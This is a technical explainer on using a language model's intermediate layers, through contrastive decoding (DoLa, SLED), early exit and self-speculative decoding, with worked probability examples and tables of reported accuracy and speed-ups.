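Suppose m gives *Seattle* 0.3 and *Olympia* 0.7, and α is 2. The logit of *Seattle* falls by 2 × (0.45 − 0.3) = 0.30, and that of *Olympia* rises by 0.60. *Seattle* was ahead by 0.12, so *Olympia* now leads by 0.78. The logit of a leading token can change by at most α, so the final layer's prediction keeps some influence, whereas DoLa replaces it.

The table shows accuracy on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR for five of the 14 models they tested.

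| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa, all layers as candidates | SLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.2% | 62.5% | 67.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.8% | 61.9% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 59.5% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 71.4% | 58.3% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4% | 36.1% | 65.6% |

The middle column is unfair to DoLa. Chuang and colleagues used a validation set to choose a narrower range of layers, and Zhang and colleagues themselves found that DoLa does worse when it can choose from all of them. The gains over ordinary decoding are a better guide, though they vary by test. SLED added 3.5 to 9.1 points in the table, but less than one point on GSM8K with each of the six Llama 2 models.

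The claim that SLED adds almost no delay also needs qualifying, because it compares SLED with DoLa, which is itself slower than ordinary decoding. On Llama 2 70B, ordinary decoding took 83 milliseconds per token, DoLa 136 and SLED 138 to 149, so SLED was 67% to 80% slower than ordinary decoding. Reading every layer causes most of this delay.

In *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, two of SLED's developers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), report gains of up to 16% on newer models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. In one example, someone buys six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10% discount. An ordinary model writes "6 x 10 = 60" and leaves out the discount. With SLED, the model multiplies again and gets 54. Rashtchian and Juan credit the middle layers, which had already predicted "x" instead of "=" after "6 x 10". Here the middle layers are right and the last layer is wrong,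 the reverse of DoLa's account of Seattle and Olympia.

Other researchers could reproduce SLED's Llama 2 results, but it took work. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) had to update the code for newer models with the SLED team's help, then searched for the best two settings for each model on GSM8K. Getting the reported gains on a new model would probably require the same work.

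Two later methods use the earlier layers differently from DoLa. In *DeLTa*, He, Takase and colleagues (2025) fit a straight line to the logits across layers and use it to adjust the final prediction. They report improvements of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA and 7.3% on GSM8K. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the early layer from the model's attention instead of its vocabulary readouts, and matches or outperforms DoLa on TruthfulQA and FACTOR. Both sets of results come from the methods' own developers, as DoLa's first results did.

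### The cut-off as a hidden cause

The cut-off in step 3 of DoLa comes from earlier work on contrastive decoding, which subtracts the predictions of a small model from those of a large one. The cut-off can improve answers by itself, because it stops a model that samples its tokens from drawing unlikely, wrong ones. A strict cut-off leaves only the top token, so sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

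*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) tested this on vision-language models with POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The cut-off alone, with no subtraction, improved sampled answers by about 2.5%, similar to the gains from various contrastive methods. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) applies the same control to longer generated answers. Evaluations of contrastive methods that sample their answers should include this control.

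The objection matters less for DoLa's main results, because Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding for the open-ended TruthfulQA questions, StrategyQA and GSM8K, and the multiple-choice tests involve no sampling. They sampled only when comparing chatbot answers, which GPT-4 judged.

### Confident mistakes

Contrasting layers seems to do little about a model's most confident mistakes. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their instruction-trained versions. The instruction-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 as the base models did. Huang, Li and colleagues then tried five remedies that work at generation time, including DoLa, which contrasts layers. None removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping at least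 97% of the correct answers.

Logit-lens results from Mistral-7B may explain why. The top token of a confident answer, right or wrong, became final only in the last 15% of the layers, and right and wrong answers looked alike until then. When the model was confidently wrong, the correct token ranked far down the vocabulary, so a contrast between layers could do little to promote it. A probe might still find a difference between right and wrong answers in the middle layers, since the logit lens misses much of what those layers contain.

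### Stopping at a middle layer

The same readouts can save time if the model stops at an intermediate layer once its prediction there is confident enough. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), or CALM, makes this decision separately for each token. After a layer, the system computes a confidence score, such as the probability of the top token. If the score passes a threshold, the system outputs the token and skips the remaining layers. If a 32-layer model outputs half of its tokens after layer 16, the total computation falls by about a quarter.

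An early exit can be wrong even when the readout is confident. In the toy model whose middle layer stored its state rotated by 90 degrees, the logit lens gave *London* a probability of 0.99, although the real output was *Paris*. Exiting at a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have produced *London*. A learned map such as the tuned lens corrects this kind of error, but no map can predict every case in which later layers change the answer.

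Mistakes also spread, because a wrong token becomes part of the input for later tokens. CALM lowers its threshold as the text grows, so it is strictest at the start, where a mistake can affect the most text. Early exits also leave hidden states missing. A token that exits at layer 16 has none for layers 17 to 32, and attention at those layers needs them when the model processes later tokens. The system has to fill them in, for example by copying the last state it computed.

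CALM lets the user specify how much loss of quality is acceptable over the whole output, and sets its thresholds to stay within that tolerance. Its text can therefore differ from the full model's.

The time saved by exiting early depends on the text. Chuang and colleagues found that LLaMA's predictions of function words, and of words copied from the question, hardly change after the middle layers. The confident factual answers in Huang and colleagues' test settled at layers 27 to 31 of 32, so even a perfect exit rule would have skipped at most five layers.

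### Drafting with some layers and checking with all of them

Speculative decoding avoids wrong exits by checking every guess. In the original version, which *FBS* (2026) traces to two papers from 2023, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, the way it processes a prompt. This is faster than generating the same tokens with the large model, which would take one pass each.

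In self-speculative decoding, the drafts come from part of the large model itself. *Draft & Verify* (2023) skips some of the intermediate layers while drafting. *LayerSkip* (2024) stops at an early layer and turns its hidden state into a token, as the logit lens does. The rest of the procedure is the same in outline:

1. Draft a few tokens, one after another, with the shortened model.
2. Run the full model once over all of them, which gives its own prediction at each position.
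3. Keep the drafts up to the first one that the full model rejects.
4. Add one token from the full model and start again.

With greedy decoding, the full model rejects any draft token that differs from its own top token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Washington State" and the early layers draft "is", "Seattle" and a comma. If the full model also chooses "is" but prefers "Olympia" next, the output is "is Olympia", and the model discards the comma because it was drafted to follow "Seattle". Every output token is the one the full model would have chosen, so the text is the same as without drafting.

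### Why the check preserves the probabilities

Sampling needs a subtler rule, because the full model may sometimes choose a token other than its favourite. Let q be the distribution from which the shortened model draws a draft and p the full model's distribution at the same position. The system accepts a drafted token v with probability

min(1, p(v) / q(v))

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to one.

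Take the probabilities from the Washington example again, and treat all other tokens as a single one.

| | *Seattle* | *Olympia* | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft distribution, q | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Full model's distribution, p | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Added as a replacement | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The early layers draft *Seattle* and *Olympia* less often than the full model would choose them, so the system always accepts these drafts. They draft something else half of the time, and the system accepts those drafts with probability 0.15 / 0.50, or 0.3, so it rejects 0.35 of all drafts. The replacements add exactly the missing probability, 0.05 for *Seattle* and 0.30 for *Olympia*.

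This works for any p and q. A token v is drafted and accepted with probability q(v) × min(1, p(v)/q(v)), which is the smaller of p(v) and q(v). The probability of a rejection equals the total amount by which p exceeds q across tokens, so replacement adds p(v) − q(v) to the probability of v when that difference is positive, and nothing otherwise. The two parts sum to p(v).

The method is guaranteed to preserve the model's output distribution, so it doesn't make the answers more accurate. The system in the example still answers *Seattle* 45% of the time, as the model alone would. A poor draft slows generation but doesn't change this distribution. The acceptance rate, 0.65 here, is the overlap between the early and final distributions, so the method is faster when the early prediction is closer to the final one.

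### How much time drafting saves

Suppose the system drafts four tokens per round, each draft takes a quarter of a full pass, and the full model accepts each draft with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The first draft survives with probability 0.8. The second survives only if both are good, with probability 0.64, and so on. The full model always adds one token of its own, so the average number of tokens per round is

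1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4

Producing the four drafts takes as much computation as one full pass, and checking them takes another. Ordinary decoding would produce two tokens with the same computation, so drafting is about 1.7 times as fast.

The next table repeats the calculation for other acceptance rates and numbers of drafts.

| Acceptance rate | 2 drafts | 4 drafts | 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
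| 50% | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 1.63 | 1.68 | 1.44 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 2.26 | 2.47 |

Long drafts speed up generation only when nearly all of their tokens are right, and poor drafts make the method slower than ordinary decoding. In practice, acceptance rates also vary within a text, because a stock phrase is much easier to draft than an unfamiliar name. A fixed draft length is therefore too short in some places and too long in others.

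*LayerSkip* reduces the work of checking drafts by reusing what the early layers computed for them, so the check runs only the remaining layers. In the example, this cuts the work from 2 passes to about 1.75 and raises the speed-up to about 1.9. Systems that skip intermediate layers can't do this as easily because, as *SpecBound* (2026) points out, the skipped layers never process the drafts, so the stored states are incomplete.

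The calculation also assumes that checking five tokens takes as long as processing one. *S3D* (2024) describes this as reasonable when there are few drafts, but adds a fixed overhead for each round. An overhead of a fifth of a pass would reduce the speed-up in the example from 1.7 to 1.5.

### Reported speed-ups

According to *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), *LayerSkip* achieved speed-ups of up to 2.16× on LLaMA models. It needs special training, in which the model randomly drops layers and learns to make predictions from early ones. SWIFT and CLaSp work without retraining the model, but their speed-ups were somewhat smaller. SWIFT, which searches for the best layers to skip while the model is running, achieved 1.3× to 1.6×, and CLaSp achieved 1.3× to 1.7× on Llama 3.

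All three figures are close to what the simple calculation gives for acceptance rates of about 80% to 95%. Their ranking isn't reliable, because they come from different models and tasks, and the *LayerSkip* figure is a maximum while the others are ranges.

Drafting can take much less computation with a separate draft model or trained draft heads. A draft head is a small addition to the model that proposes later tokens, and Medusa uses several at once. Published speed-ups for these methods were measured on other models and hardware, so the formula gives a cleaner comparison. The table assumes four drafts per round.

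| Drafter | Cost of one draft, in full passes | Speed-up at 60% acceptance | Speed-up at 80% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the model itself | 1/4 | 1.15 | 1.68 |
| Separate small model | 1/10 | 1.65 | 2.40 |
| Trained head | 1/20 | 1.92 | 2.80 |

These compute figures are illustrative. If a self-drafting model makes four drafts at a quarter of a pass each, it can't exceed a 2.5-fold speedup, because even when every draft is right it produces five tokens for two passes of compute. A head that uses a twentieth of a pass per draft beats that limit at 80% acceptance. But drafters that use less compute may also be less accurate, and a head at 60% acceptance is only slightly faster than a self-drafter at 80%. Self-drafting also needs no second model in memory, which is why *S3D* recommends it for small graphics processors, and some versions need no training.

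### Choosing layers and draft lengths during generation

Newer systems mostly try to get more drafted tokens accepted or to waste less work on bad drafts. *CLaSp* (2025) can choose a new set of layers to skip before every round. According to *KnapSpec* (2026), *CLaSp* chooses them by comparing hidden states from the previous check. *KnapSpec* also describes DEL, which adjusts both the exit layer and the number of tokens it drafts in each round.

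*ConfLayers* (2026) shows how much the choice of layers can matter. It first skips layers at regular intervals, then uses the tokens generated this way to search for a better set of layers to skip. On GSM8K with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the full model accepted an average of 1.42 drafted tokens using the first set the search found, and 9.13 after seven more rounds of searching. These figures come from one model and one kind of text, school maths solutions, which contain many predictable phrases.

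*HiSpec* (2025) uses a second readout to reduce the computation spent on checking. A shallow layer drafts tokens, a middle layer rejects those it predicts are unlikely, and the full model runs only after enough drafts have passed. The middle layer can wrongly reject a good draft, which wastes some work, but only the last layer can approve a token for the final output.

Nearly all these systems are designed for models built as a stack of similar layers, any of which can be skipped. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* notes that hybrid models don't fit this design because their layers contain different kinds of components. Skipping two layers in such a model may remove two different computations, so a drafter has to choose which kind of component to leave out as well as how many layers.
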